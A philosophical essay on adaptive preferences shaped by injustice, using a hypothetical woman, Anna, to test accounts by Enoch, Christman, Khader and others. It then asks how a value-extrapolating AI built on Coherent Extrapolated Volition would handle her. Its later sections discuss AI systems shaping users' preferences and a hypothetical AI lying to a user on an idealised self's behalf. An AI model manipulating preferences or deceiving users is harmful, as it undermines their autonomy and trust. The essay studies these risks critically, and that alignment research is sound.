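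A person may also want to keep the selves that her past gave her. In *The Souls of Black Folk* (1903), W. E. B. Du Bois described the Black American's "twoness", the feeling of being both an American and a Negro, with two souls in conflict in one body. He also described always having to see oneself through the eyes of contemptuous people. He wrote that the Black American longs to merge this double self into a better one, but "he wishes neither of the older selves to be lost". Without slavery and racism, there would have been no such conflict, but the people in whom the two selves met would not have existed either.

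Du Bois wanted to be rid of the contempt and exclusion of racism but to keep what he thought Black Americans had to teach the world, much of which they had learned under slavery and its aftermath. He made that division as someone who knew both parts. Anna might make a similar one if she came to think she could keep the refuge and lose the shame. The surveyor, who has never had either, would have no particular insight into how to separate them.

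## Tests that need no counterfactual self

The surveyor was supposed to check Anna's wish to be more selfless. Several philosophers have proposed checks that need no surveyor and rely only on facts about the actual Anna. These checks are based on where her wish came from, what she thinks of it, what else she could have chosen, or what she says once her circumstances change.

### Where the wish came from

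Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, discusses a woman in a very conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers this, and Enoch supposes that she also approves of the preference and that no part of her rebels against it. He calls cases like hers deep oppression.

On Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account, a desire is a person's own if she wants to have it and wants to act on it. The hungry woman's preference and Anna's ideal both easily meet this test. Enoch thinks perfect inner harmony may only show how thorough the oppression was, so he rejects any test based only on a person's inner states.

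On his own test, a preference is less than fully autonomous if unjust conditions shaped it "in the appropriate way" and violated the rights of the person who has it, even if she endorses it. By autonomy he means living by commitments that are one's own. The fox who gives up on grapes he cannot reach may be a little irrational, but his new preference is still his. If the grapes had belonged to the fox and Aesop had taken them away, the fox's indifference to them would no longer be autonomous.

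Enoch adds "in the appropriate way" because of cases like this one. A kidnapper locks a man in a room for years with little but a piano, and after his release the man still loves to play. Enoch thinks this love is the man's own, because the injustice of his captivity has nothing to do with the playing. He admits that he has no general rule for separating such cases from the others. He also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so a preference is less autonomous if the injustice was graver or shaped it more.

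Anna's ideal fails this test if her parents wronged her by teaching her that a woman's needs come last. Her work at the refuge does better, because the injustice explains less of it. The man whose depression began at thirteen may pass. Enoch says that if hardship without injustice leads someone to settle for very little, and no part of him objects, his preference may have no autonomy deficit. Enoch allows for other defects, such as false beliefs or a lack of competence. A doctor who doubted the man's wish to be left alone would have to appeal to one of those.

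The counterexample in Pettigrew's *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (2024) is a gay man in a severely homophobic society who prizes his self-sufficiency. He cannot stop the street attacks and police intimidation alone, so he grudgingly joins an activist group. Over the years he comes to value the collective struggle, and he would now choose it even if he could win alone. Oppression shaped this preference directly, yet Pettigrew would hesitate to call it nonautonomous.

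The phrase "in the appropriate way" does not help Enoch here. The activist joined the group because of the injustice, whereas the kidnapped man's love of the piano had nothing to do with the wrong done to him. Enoch's better reply is that people can make a preference their own by endorsing it later, perhaps after understanding what was wrong with its origin. The activist knows why he had to join and is glad of his comrades anyway. Anna could also endorse her ideal, but Enoch suggests that the motives behind the endorsement must be autonomous too, and she might endorse it out of the same dutifulness that her parents taught her. The activist's endorsement does not raise this worry, because he did not learn from homophobia to treat his own unhappiness as a failing.

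Pettigrew's other objection is that the test may be circular. He takes it to be a partial mark of an oppressive society that people don't get what they want, or get it only because the society has bent their wants in a bad way. He then imagines a society in which the roles open to women involve caring for others and the roles open to men reward pursuing their own interests. The women grow up moderately altruistic, the men grow up moderately self-centred, and everyone gets a role that suits them. There are two consistent ways to describe this society:

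1. It is oppressive, so the women's preferences are bad adaptations, so satisfying them does not count in its favour, which supports calling it oppressive.
2. It is not oppressive, so the women's preferences are their own, and since it satisfies them, there is little reason to call it oppressive.

Pettigrew worries that there may be no fact about which description is right. The question about the society would then be indeterminate, like the question of how a coin that nobody tossed would have landed.

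Enoch accepts that we can't define an injustice by the damage to autonomy it is supposed to explain. But we can identify injustice in other ways, such as by asking whether a woman in Pettigrew's society who wanted a man's role could get one, or whether Anna's parents ever told her brother that his needs come last. The answers don't depend on how contented anyone is. The circularity remains a problem for a helper who thinks that an unequal arrangement wrongs nobody as long as everyone likes it.

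### What she thinks when she learns its history

John Christman has the person herself judge how her desire developed. Mele, in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions Christman set out in 1991. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational. In Christman's 2009 version, the test is whether a person who reflected on how she came to have a trait would feel and judge that it cannot be part of an acceptable story of her life. This is an improvement, because someone can hate the teacher who drilled French into her and still be happy to speak it well.

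Anna passes both versions if, on learning how her parents formed her ideal, she thinks she was lucky in her parents. She could fail only if something distorts her reflection. Martin (2024), in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy*, points out that Christman's example of a woman whose autonomy oppression has diminished is someone with no education whom others punished for being curious about different lives. Nobody did this to Anna. Martin argues that a culture can also undermine autonomy by supplying the ideas people reflect with. She cites Joel Anderson and Axel Honneth's example of a man who will find it hard to value staying at home with his children if "stay-at-home dad" is a euphemism for "unemployed". If the only word Anna has for a woman who keeps her evenings for herself is "selfish", she can reflect carefully and still decide against doing so.

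Deep oppression is a serious problem for Christman because the more thoroughly an upbringing teaches someone to accept oppression, the better she does on his test. The hungry woman would look back on her training with approval. Christman largely accepts this and allows that oppression can be compatible with autonomy. He thinks it would be dangerous to make equal relationships a requirement of autonomy, because anyone who chose a life of deference would then be nonautonomous by definition. He also does not require that people be able to reject their commitments. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Politics of Persons*, he thinks this would be unrealistic because some commitments define people so completely.

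Enoch suggests that he and Christman may not be far apart, since both deny that an oppressive history by itself justifies interference. Christman reserves "autonomous" for preferences that others should not override, and Enoch uses it for preferences that are really the person's own. If so, passing Christman's test protects Anna from coercion but does not show a helper whether her ideal is a reliable guide to what would be good for her.

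Enoch finds his verdict on the hungry woman almost irresistibly plausible. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion, gives some reason to doubt that most people would share it. The researchers described a woman who endures domestic violence and varied the cultural setting. Respondents often thought she had adapted her attitudes, but they tended to see those attitudes as rational, free and a reflection of who she was. Their gender and politics affected their answers, but the cultural setting did not.

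This evidence does not refute Enoch. Respondents may have thought the woman was making the best of bad options, and Enoch agrees that such a choice can be autonomous. Some also tended to blame her, so calling her free may have been partly a way of holding her responsible. Still, theories that rely on what seems obvious about oppressed women are relying on judgments that not everyone shares.

### What else she could have chosen

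Terlazzo, in *Adaptive preferences and children's options*, holds that a preference is autonomous only if the person was exposed, while developing it, to alternatives that were both live and valuable. A live alternative is, roughly, one she could seriously imagine taking. The test places no limit on what she may end up preferring.

Anna's ideal fails the test because nobody around her taught her anything different. If a nun turned down a university place and a man she loved to enter her order, and now wants exactly what Anna wants, her wish passes. The man with depression is harder to place. The school and friends he had at thirteen were valuable, but his illness may have stopped them from being real options for him.

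One objection is that somebody has to decide which options are valuable. A woman might think hard about three ways of life and choose one, then be told that her choice was not autonomous because all three were worthless. Enoch thinks that someone who actively chooses the least bad of several bad options is still partly the author of her life.

Terlazzo can reply that a preference that fails the test loses only its claim to *full* deference. She wants to respect adults' existing preferences, including adaptive ones, and to prevent children from forming adaptive preferences. Anna's family should therefore make sure her niece has real choices and treat Anna's own ideal with respect. This is sensible advice about the niece, but Anna would still not know whether to keep trying to be more selfless.

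### What she wants, and whether she might change her mind

A simpler approach is to judge a preference by its content. Nussbaum thinks a woman's preference to put up with abuse should not have the same role in social policy as a preference to protect her bodily integrity. A government can apply this rule without knowing anyone's history.

According to Enoch, though, the content of a preference is a faulty test of autonomy for two reasons. If someone used unjust means to improve a woman's preferences, the new preferences would be fine in content but not her own. And someone could come to almost any preference freely. A woman might go hungry for her husband out of pure love, in a place where nobody expected it. Pettigrew makes the second point with Virginia Woolf's "Angel in the House", a woman who took the leg if there was chicken and sat in the draught if there was one. If a man in a fairly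 equal society came to the same preferences by reflection, Pettigrew suspects we would find them strange but almost laudable. Anna is very like the Angel, so we cannot tell from the content of her ideal that anything is wrong with it.

Serene Khader combines content with history and conversation in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), which she wrote with development work in mind. On her definition, a preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it meets three conditions:

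1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. She formed it under conditions that do not support basic flourishing.
3. We believe that she might be persuaded to change it if she examined it and had better conditions.

The third condition separates shallow preferences, which people give up when they get better options or learn relevant facts, from deep ones, which they keep even then.

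The hungry woman clearly meets the first two conditions. Anna may not meet the first, because she is healthy and has friends and work she is good at. Always being tired, and ashamed of it, is a bad way to live, but it does not obviously fall below *basic* flourishing. If it doesn't, her ideal would not count as adaptive, whatever her parents did. The depressed man's isolation probably meets the first condition, and he might well change his mind if treatment worked.

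Deep oppression is again the main difficulty for Khader. If the hungry woman were so convinced that she would go on starving herself among well-fed, equal neighbours, her preference would be deep and so not adaptive. Khader can answer that if she keeps the preference in good circumstances, it really is hers. We can still call it bad for her, because the first condition does not depend on what she thinks.

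The third condition is also awkward for Anna in particular, because she gives way so easily. On Monday a determined volunteer could probably talk her into keeping her evenings, and on Tuesday her aunt could talk her out of it. So even if she could be persuaded, that would not show that her ideal is shallow.

### What she could accept in a fair bargain

Another kind of test comes from the social contract tradition, which holds that an arrangement is justified if everyone could agree to it. Jean Hampton applied this idea to personal relationships. She asked whether both people could reasonably accept how their relationship divides costs and benefits in an informed, unforced agreement. Each would think only of their own interests and would not count what they gain from affection or a sense of duty.

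The arrangement between Anna and her brother clearly fails the test. She does all the caring for their relatives and he does none, and nobody thinking of her own interests would agree to that. But the result depends only on how they share the work, so it would be the same if Anna had no ideal of selflessness and did the caring because she was afraid of a quarrel.

*Feminism, Adaptive Preferences, and Social Contract Theory* (Walsh 2015) applies contract theory to preferences, looking at what caused a preference and how the person justifies keeping it. Anna's ideal would probably fail on both counts. People who had to agree on how to bring up girls and boys would be unlikely to accept teaching one sex that it counts for less. Anna's justification, that this is how a woman should be, relies on a rule those people would have rejected.

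A critic can object that the theorist built the answer in from the start. Anna does not think only of her own interests, so it is unsurprising that a bargainer who did would reject her life. This is a good objection if the bargainer's wish is supposed to be evidence of what Anna wants. It has less force if the bargain is only meant to help her see the division of work without the affection and duty that usually hide it. Even then, as with the surveyor's wish for free evenings, the helper could skip the bargain and just point out that her brother never takes a turn.

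### Changing things now and asking again

All these tests assess Anna's present wish. A helper could instead change her circumstances and, two years later, ask her again what she would change about herself. Suppose her brother starts taking his turn, the town pays for a carer on Thursdays, and people at the refuge stop praising her for never going home.

This test ends the injustice from today and leaves Anna's past and mind as they were, unlike the scenarios in which she grows up differently or someone edits the belief in her head. Anna, who remembers both arrangements, then tells the helper what she wants. The women in Andhra Pradesh who came to want clean water went through something similar. The method probably works best for the man with depression, since a doctor can treat the illness and ask him about company afterwards. Enoch's test gives no reason to question his wish if nobody wronged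 him, but this test works the same way whether an injustice or an illness caused the wish.

The answer can still be hard to interpret. If Anna gives her free Thursdays to a neighbour and says she would like to be more selfless, the ideal may suit her, or her upbringing may still be influencing her despite the changes. If she says she wants to keep her evenings, she may have discovered something about herself, or she may have picked up her new friends' opinions. The change may also hurt her. People do not regard all their values as negotiable, and being asked to weigh this one against a free evening could feel to her like betraying her mother.

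The best answer to these worries is to make only changes that Anna has a right to anyway. It is fair for her brother to take his turn whether or not she enjoys the time, so the helper does not need her later answer to justify the change. This also deals with Enoch's point that unjust means can spoil even an improvement in someone's preferences. But the method takes time, and it is no use to a doctor whose patient is unconscious or dying.

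### Which tests bring a counterfactual back

Most of these tests still depend on something that may never have happened.

| Test | What the helper may have to know |
|---|---|
| Enoch's causal history | Whether she would have had the wish without the injustice |
| Christman's reflection | How she would react to learning where the wish came from |
| Terlazzo's options | Which alternatives she could seriously have taken |
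| Khader's definition | Whether discussion and better conditions might change her mind |
| Contract tests | What people would accept in a fair bargain |
| Changing things now | Nothing, once the change has happened |

Christman's and Khader's questions are hypothetical, but they are about the actual Anna, and a helper can usually settle them by telling her about her upbringing or improving her conditions. Terlazzo's test requires knowing which choices were open to Anna, but not which one she would have made. The people in a contract test have no upbringing to imagine differently. The theorist specifies their motives, so working out what they would accept is more like calculating than predicting how someone's life would have gone.

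Enoch's test is the one that can require imagining a different childhood. He objects to living by commitments that a person has *only* because of an injustice, and he allows that a preference may be autonomous if something innocent would have been enough to cause it. Suppose Anna's church taught boys and girls alike to put others first. Whether her ideal passes may then depend on whether the church alone would have produced it. To find out, the helper would have to imagine her childhood without her parents' teaching, which is scenario B. If she had only a one-half chance of forming the ideal anyway, there may be no fact about whether it passes.

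This is still a much smaller question than the one the surveyor was supposed to answer. The helper needs to know only whether one wish would have survived, not what the other Anna would have wanted instead. In many cases the answer is clear. It is hard to believe that the hungry woman would be starving herself if no one had ever expected women to eat less than men.

### When a wish fails

A test that finds something wrong with a wish does not show what should replace it. Enoch thinks that a nonautonomous preference loses some of the protection against interference that autonomy normally gives, but he stresses that this is not itself a reason to interfere. Interventions often fail, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether a woman's preference is distorted or she is sensibly choosing the best of bad options.

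In the hungry woman's case the replacement is easy to find, because everyone needs food. We know this from biology, not from any of the tests. A helper has no comparable knowledge of what Anna should aim at if her ideal fails. Her resentment suggests that she would like an evening to herself, but not how she should spend it, or whether she should care for her relatives less or just share the work.

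A helper who rejects the ideal will be tempted to replace it with the surveyor's wishes or the helper's own. The helper can instead tell Anna why the ideal is suspect, make sure her brother takes his turn, and let her choose what replaces it.

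## What a value-extrapolating AI could do without a single answer

An AI built to act on extrapolated volition has to say what Anna would have wanted, because that is where it gets its instructions. A helper can avoid the question by letting her choose what replaces her ideal. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, distinguishes ideal-adviser theories, which try to say what a person's good is, from CEV, which is supposed to be a way of finding out what to do. A theory of well-being can leave Anna's case unsettled, just as a theory of heaps can leave it unsettled whether some piles of sand are heaps. But the AI still has to decide what to do about Thursday evening, even if it decides to do nothing.

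Yudkowsky says that CEV extrapolates a population rather than any one individual, and he would like it to produce a small set of background rules, not manage individual lives. A personal version is easier to think about, and the problem remains when the AI extrapolates everyone, since most people grew up under some form of patriarchy.

### Spread, muddle and distance

In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky uses three quantities to describe how unclear a volition is. *Spread* is the unpredictability mentioned earlier. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when a man would not want a banana once he had one but would complain indignantly if he didn't get one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the person as she is now. It is short if she would readily agree, medium if she would need long education and argument before the volition seemed obvious, and long if she would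 find it incomprehensible.

Anna is muddled about her evenings, since she resents losing them and is ashamed of wanting them. The surveyor's wishes are harder to classify. Anna can comprehend them, because she understands why another woman likes a free evening, but no argument would give her the surveyor's past.

All three quantities weaken a reason to act, and they weaken a reason to make something happen more than a reason to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. In Anna's case, an AI might delay her if she were about to sign away her savings to pay for an aunt's care and would predictably regret it, but it would not push her towards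 surveying.

When people's future depends on decisions they have not yet made, the AI should leave their options open and wait. A young AI should never guess. If people's extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable and contradictory, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

Yudkowsky warns that the three quantities are ad hoc and that he expects to replace them. Later in the paper he reconsiders the rules about how strongly the AI may act. He thinks they might belong in a pleasant world that CEV could create, but not necessarily in CEV's starting procedure, because they could make the programmers' first attempt too hard to change. He keeps the ban on guessing and repeats near the end that nobody should force an inadequate method to give an answer.

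His worry about inertia also applies to Anna. While the AI waits, she goes on living as her parents taught her to, so waiting isn't neutral. A rule that makes change harder to justify than continuity favours whatever the formative condition has already produced.

### Confident answers that disagree

Spread measures uncertainty within one way of extrapolating a person. Each scenario is a different way, so spread doesn't measure how much the answer depends on the choice of scenario. In the invented figures used earlier, the chance that Anna would want a life of caring for relatives was 0.9 in scenario A, which removes only her belief, and 0.1 in scenario C, the adoption. An AI that used only one of these scenarios would find little spread and have no reason to call a programmer, but it would conclude that she would want this life if it used A and that she wouldn't if it used C. The rule against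 guessing would stop the AI only if it used scenario B, where the chance is 0.5.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes the *normative* problem of deciding what an AI should aim at from the *epistemic* problem of finding out what people want. Spread is part of the epistemic problem, but deciding which Anna to consult is a normative problem that better predictions cannot settle.

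If extrapolating humanity gives no coherent result, Yudkowsky thinks it is acceptable, though dangerous, to try another plausible definition of "want". He would try few definitions, accept one that is good enough and judge them only on coherence. He would not force agreement where there is none, and he would have someone he calls a Last Judge check that the answer makes sense.

He meant this for disagreement among people, and it would work badly for disagreement among versions of Anna. Suppose an answer counts as definite if the chance that she has a given wish is at least 0.8 or at most 0.2. Scenario A then gives definite answers about all three wishes, and she wants a life of caring, the refuge and a say over household money. Scenario C also gives three definite answers, but she wants only the say over money. Scenario B gives a definite answer only about money. A search for definite answers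 would discard B, which is probably what most people mean by a different upbringing, and accept whichever of A and C it tried first.

### Letting the person decide how to be extrapolated

CEV leaves such choices to the person through the clause *extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated*. But Anna would use that clause to keep her ideal and discard her resentment, because her parents also taught her which of her desires deserve to be taken seriously. The AI could ask how she would want to be extrapolated if they had never taught her that, but it would have to choose a scenario to find the answer, and it was asking her because it didn't know which scenario to choose.

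*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that preferences about how to settle conflicts between values are themselves values, so people can disagree about those too. Appealing to Anna's higher-level preferences does not help her if the same upbringing shaped them.

Yudkowsky replies that nobody can start from nothing. The programmers need a starting procedure good enough for asking people what a better procedure would be, and it can then revise or replace itself. He compares this to an AI that is just clever enough to improve its own code. The starting procedure can contain mistakes, as long as revision would remove them.

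Whether Anna's mistake is of that sort depends on what evidence the revision can use. A pupil who has learned from a faulty multiplication table that seven eights are fifty-four will never find the error by checking her homework against that table, but she will if she counts out seven rows of eight beans. Anna's own tiredness and the lives of other women could give her a similar independent check. A procedure that lets her notice them might correct itself, but one that consults only her considered opinion of herself probably would not.

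One advantage of extrapolating everyone together is that people with other upbringings can correct what Anna learned from hers, but only as far as those upbringings really differ. If most of the world's people learned that women should put themselves last, their agreement may look like coherence even though it comes from a shared injustice. Yudkowsky hopes that knowledge and reflection would dissolve such agreements, but he admits that CEV might give results he would find distasteful. He thinks the programmers would then be entitled to switch it off, but not to steer it towards the result they prefer.

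The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), doubts that any procedure is privileged in this way. He examines the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of her would value. There are many ways to idealise someone, they may lead to different values, and we can't ask an idealised self which way is right without first choosing one. He still thinks it can be useful to imagine such selves and consult them. But at some point a person has to decide what to care about, and there may be no prior fact for her to discover. Anna would make that decision with the character her parents gave her, but it would at least be a decision somebody actually made, unlike the surveyor's wishes.

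### Four rules for an AI with several Annas

Suppose the AI accepts that no scenario is the right one, and has the three scenarios in which Anna exists, with their invented probabilities. It could still follow one of several rules.

**The AI could act only on wishes that hold in every scenario.** With a cut-off of 0.8, it would secure Anna a say over household money and leave the caring and the refuge alone. Arbital recommends something similar when people's extrapolated volitions disagree. If nearly everyone wants not to be killed by an AI but people differ about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the killing and not interfere with the toppings.

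This is the safest of the rules, but it helps Anna least because it doesn't cover most of what she cares about. It is also fragile, since adding a childhood in a community that holds all property in common was enough, in the earlier discussion, to remove even the wish about money.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study a mathematical relative of this rule. They model a person whose state of mind, θ, can change, and who judges what the AI does differently in each state. A *policy*, π, is a plan for how the AI behaves. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if

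EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the total reward to be expected as judged from state θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. In one of their examples, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. As he is, Bob never wants to see them, but if the AI turned him into a believer he would always want to. Only doing nothing passes the test. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, expect that it would often recommend inaction in real cases as well.

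The states in this model are ones a person could reach, and nobody can put Anna into the state of having been adopted, so the result applies to her only by analogy. But the test still helps her, because it compares actions and does not require the different selves to want the same things. If the AI arranged a paid carer for Thursdays, the present Anna would spend the time at the refuge and an Anna with the surveyor's tastes would stay at home, and both might prefer this to no carer. An Anna from a strict household might think it disgraceful to pay a stranger to nurse an aunt, and then arranging the carer would fail the test too.

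**Averaging the scenarios** with equal weights gives chances of 0.93 for a say over household money, 0.5 for a life of caring and about 0.37 for the refuge. This rule always gives a number, which may be its main attraction, but an earlier section showed how much the choice of weights matters. Even with equal weights, the result depends on how the person drawing up the list divides it into scenarios, as the next table shows.

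| Scenarios on the list, equally weighted | Say over money | Life of caring | Refuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| A, B, C and an adoption into a second country, with the same chances as C | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| A, B, C and a second edit at forty, with the same chances as A | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

An AI that acted on whatever was more likely than not would help Anna keep caring for her relatives if the list had two edits, but not if it had two adoptions, even though nobody would have learned anything new about Anna.

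An average can also recommend something that no version of her wants. If one Anna would devote her life to her relatives and another would have nothing to do with nursing, neither may want to nurse half the week. Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest a better method, which is to simulate several versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and have some of them vote and trade votes in a parliament. Since each member has lived only one life, nobody has to experience every possible first kiss, as Sobel's adviser did. A member with the surveyor's tastes might care little whether Anna stays at the refuge and a great deal whether she gets any rest, while a member close to the present Anna might feel the opposite. They could agree that she stays at the refuge and gets two free evenings.

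But somebody must still allot the seats and decide what happens if the members do not agree. In one version of the idea, proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the fallback is to make one member, chosen at random, a dictator. Arbital describes a danger in this version that Thomas Cederborg pointed out, which is that it rewards malice. If 1% of members want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell would be a hundred times as bad as the best outcome is good, the others will concede almost anything to avoid the 1% risk. Anna's possible selves are unlikely to be malicious, but one who thought that all pleasure was wicked could win large concessions from the rest in the same way.

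**The AI could let the present Anna choose the scenario.** This most obviously respects her, and it is closest to the clause in CEV. But she might reject all three scenarios and choose the childhood mentioned earlier, which leaves her with no resentment. With that childhood, she would probably want a life of caring even more than she does now, and she might not want a say over household money, the one wish she had in every scenario.

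Carroll and colleagues call a similar effect reward lock-in. In their example, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot that learned his preferences at the start and keeps serving them. If he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought at that time, the chatbot may encourage them, even though he would otherwise have come to question them. Giving the present Anna authority over the scenario has the same drawback, because the AI would be relying on judgments shaped by her upbringing to decide how to check for that upbringing's effects.

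A comment on a forum post called *CEV* proposes a narrower role for the person's own judgment. It suggests disregarding a heroin addict's craving if his past self would have wanted it gone, and if he would agree that losing it was good once it was gone and little else had changed. The man whose depression began at thirteen could pass both parts of this test, since at twelve he would hardly have wanted to become someone who wishes to be left alone. Anna fails the first part, because she has no earlier self who knew any other way to live.

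**The AI could extrapolate only forwards, from better conditions.** This is the earlier test of improving Anna's circumstances and asking her again, except that the AI predicts her answer first. The rule uses no figure from the three scenarios, because Anna's circumstances don't improve at forty in any of them.

Of the four rules, this one seems best suited to Anna, since the AI could bring about the conditions it imagines and then see whether it had predicted her correctly. But this rule gives up on finding out what she lost. If the surveyor would have loved mathematics but Anna at forty cannot bear it, the AI will never suggest it. Someone also has to decide which conditions count as better. That list is much shorter than a list of childhoods, but a helper who thought that daughters owe their parents everything would write a different one.

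### Who writes the list

All these rules give some power to whoever lists the scenarios or conditions. Even under the rule that Anna chooses, it matters which lives she hears about before choosing.

A comment on *CEV*, apparently ironic, describes how it might feel to have this power. The commenter says that people disagree with him only because they grew up in deprived or abusive surroundings, or have illusions they haven't overcome, and that in the CEV they will of course get over it. Anyone who asks what Anna would want without patriarchy could be tempted to explain away disagreement in the same way, even if their views about patriarchy are correct.

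The post argues that extrapolation makes agreement harder. A Marxist, a libertarian and a fundamentalist Christian may treat their neighbours in much the same way but want to design very different universes. The more of a person's ideals an AI works out, the further apart people are likely to end up. The post therefore suggests first finding what people's present wishes have in common, then extrapolating only that. This would limit the power of the list, since nobody could add a wish that no actual person has. For Anna, it would mean starting from wishes she has on both good and bad days, such as wanting the women at the refuge to be safe.

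Arbital also suggests what an AI could do when the answer depends on how the question is put. Its example is a man who prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI might work out what he would ask for if someone explained to him that his preferences are circular. If this varies widely with the explanation, the AI can fall back on something simpler, such as letting him pick his own toppings and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous. Anna, who agrees on Monday with a volunteer and on Tuesday with her aunt, seems a good candidate for this simpler help.

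The same page says that giving a vegetarian pepperoni on the grounds that she would enjoy the taste would be unhelpful. Her ideal rightly outweighs the pleasure. An AI that gave Anna free evenings against her will because she would enjoy them might be making the same mistake, unless it had a reason to treat her ideal differently from the vegetarian's. That reason would have to come from a judgment about how Anna acquired her ideal or what it does to her.

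### When the AI shapes the wishes

An AI that talks to Anna every day will change what she wants as well as find it out. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which altering what people saw changed the emotions they expressed in their posts. The changes were very small, and emotions in posts are not lasting values, so this is weak evidence about what years with a personal assistant would do to someone. But it does show that this kind of influence doesn't require argument or persuasion.

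Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what an AI should do for someone whose preferences can change. All of them either risk giving the AI a reason to influence people in undesirable ways or make it too cautious to be useful. They count CEV as an example of judging everything from one privileged state of mind. They see nothing wrong with this if the chosen state leads to good behaviour, but somebody has to choose it, and that choice is normative. They note that the same person will trust different states depending on the story told about the same mathematical model. Bob the conspiracy theorist seems plainly corrupted, but if the same numbers described a man whom an AI had taught to love something worthwhile, the influence might seem welcome. So we cannot tell from the numbers alone whether Anna's ideal is more like a conspiracy theory or an education.

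Even if an AI chooses well which state of mind to serve, serving it can change the person in unexpected ways. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. If an AI helped him become a poet, he would wish it hadn't. Likewise, if an AI trained Anna as a surveyor because the other Anna loves surveying, she could come to regret it.

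Under one of the eight definitions, the AI's actions are judged by the preferences the person would have had if the AI had done nothing. This counterfactual is much easier to state than any of Anna's. It protects her preferences from the AI's influence but not from her parents', since she would still have had the same upbringing.

Kanwal and Tran think influence is unavoidable and want to set limits on it. They note that feminist scholars and critical race theorists refuse to take preferences at face value when inequality has shaped them. They describe preferences as layered, from passing wants through practical goals to a person's identity and values, and they propose that an AI should not cause too much conflict between the layers. If D(t) measures that conflict at time t, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later conflict less weight, an acceptable course of events must satisfy

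Σ γᵗ D(t) ≤ ε,

where ε is the amount of conflict the designers will tolerate.

This is sensible for most people. Someone who overworks to support a family he never sees would benefit from an assistant that noticed the contradiction. In Anna, though, the conflict is between a passing want for an evening to herself and an identity built on having no wants. An AI could satisfy the inequality by helping her to stop resenting anything, and she would then resemble the hungry woman, whose inner harmony Enoch took as a possible sign of how thorough her oppression was. The proposal also requires that she endorse the result in retrospect, but she would be judging it by preferences the AI had helped to form. Anna would therefore depend on the limits that Kanwal and Tran add on manipulation and on distorting what people believe. Her resentment is one of the few signs she has that something is wrong,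 so an AI should be slow to remove it.

### Critics who limit extrapolation or reject it

Several recent writers would give an AI less to extrapolate, or nothing. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because whatever idealised people want counts as correct. They propose a floor of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness that no wish can override, and they leave most other disagreements about values to people. Suppose an AI concluded that an idealised Anna would want it to lie to her and say that the town had already paid for the Thursday carer and could not get its money back. CEV might permit the lie, but the floor forbids it, which protects someone who gives way easily.

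The floor leaves Anna's main question open, because an AI can be accurate, competent, honest and lawful while helping her to be either more selfless or less. Kazeev and Phan respond to the charge that the floor reflects one culture by arguing that each part has a standard independent of anyone's preferences, just as the facts are the standard for accuracy. No comparable standard would determine how many evenings a woman should keep for herself.

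*Positive Alignment* (2026) keeps the aim of helping people flourish but does not assume that their flourishing extrapolates to a coherent end point. It expects many people and organisations to keep pursuing different goals, and proposes that AI systems support flourishing while they do so. An AI would then not need to pick one version of Anna, but to support her flourishing, it would still need some idea of whether selflessness is part of it.

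In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) more completely reject the assumption behind CEV that people share a deep and perhaps hidden objective that everyone's better self would endorse, which would make all disagreement a result of misunderstanding. They think societies hold together because they have ways of settling conflicts, even though their members want different things. In their view, an AI should therefore learn what is appropriate in each setting and help people live together.

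This appeals for Anna and her brother because an AI could help them agree on a rota for the relatives without working out what either of them would want after a different childhood. But Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a shared sense of what is appropriate can also keep bad behaviour in place, and in Anna's town everybody already agrees about who should look after the aunts.
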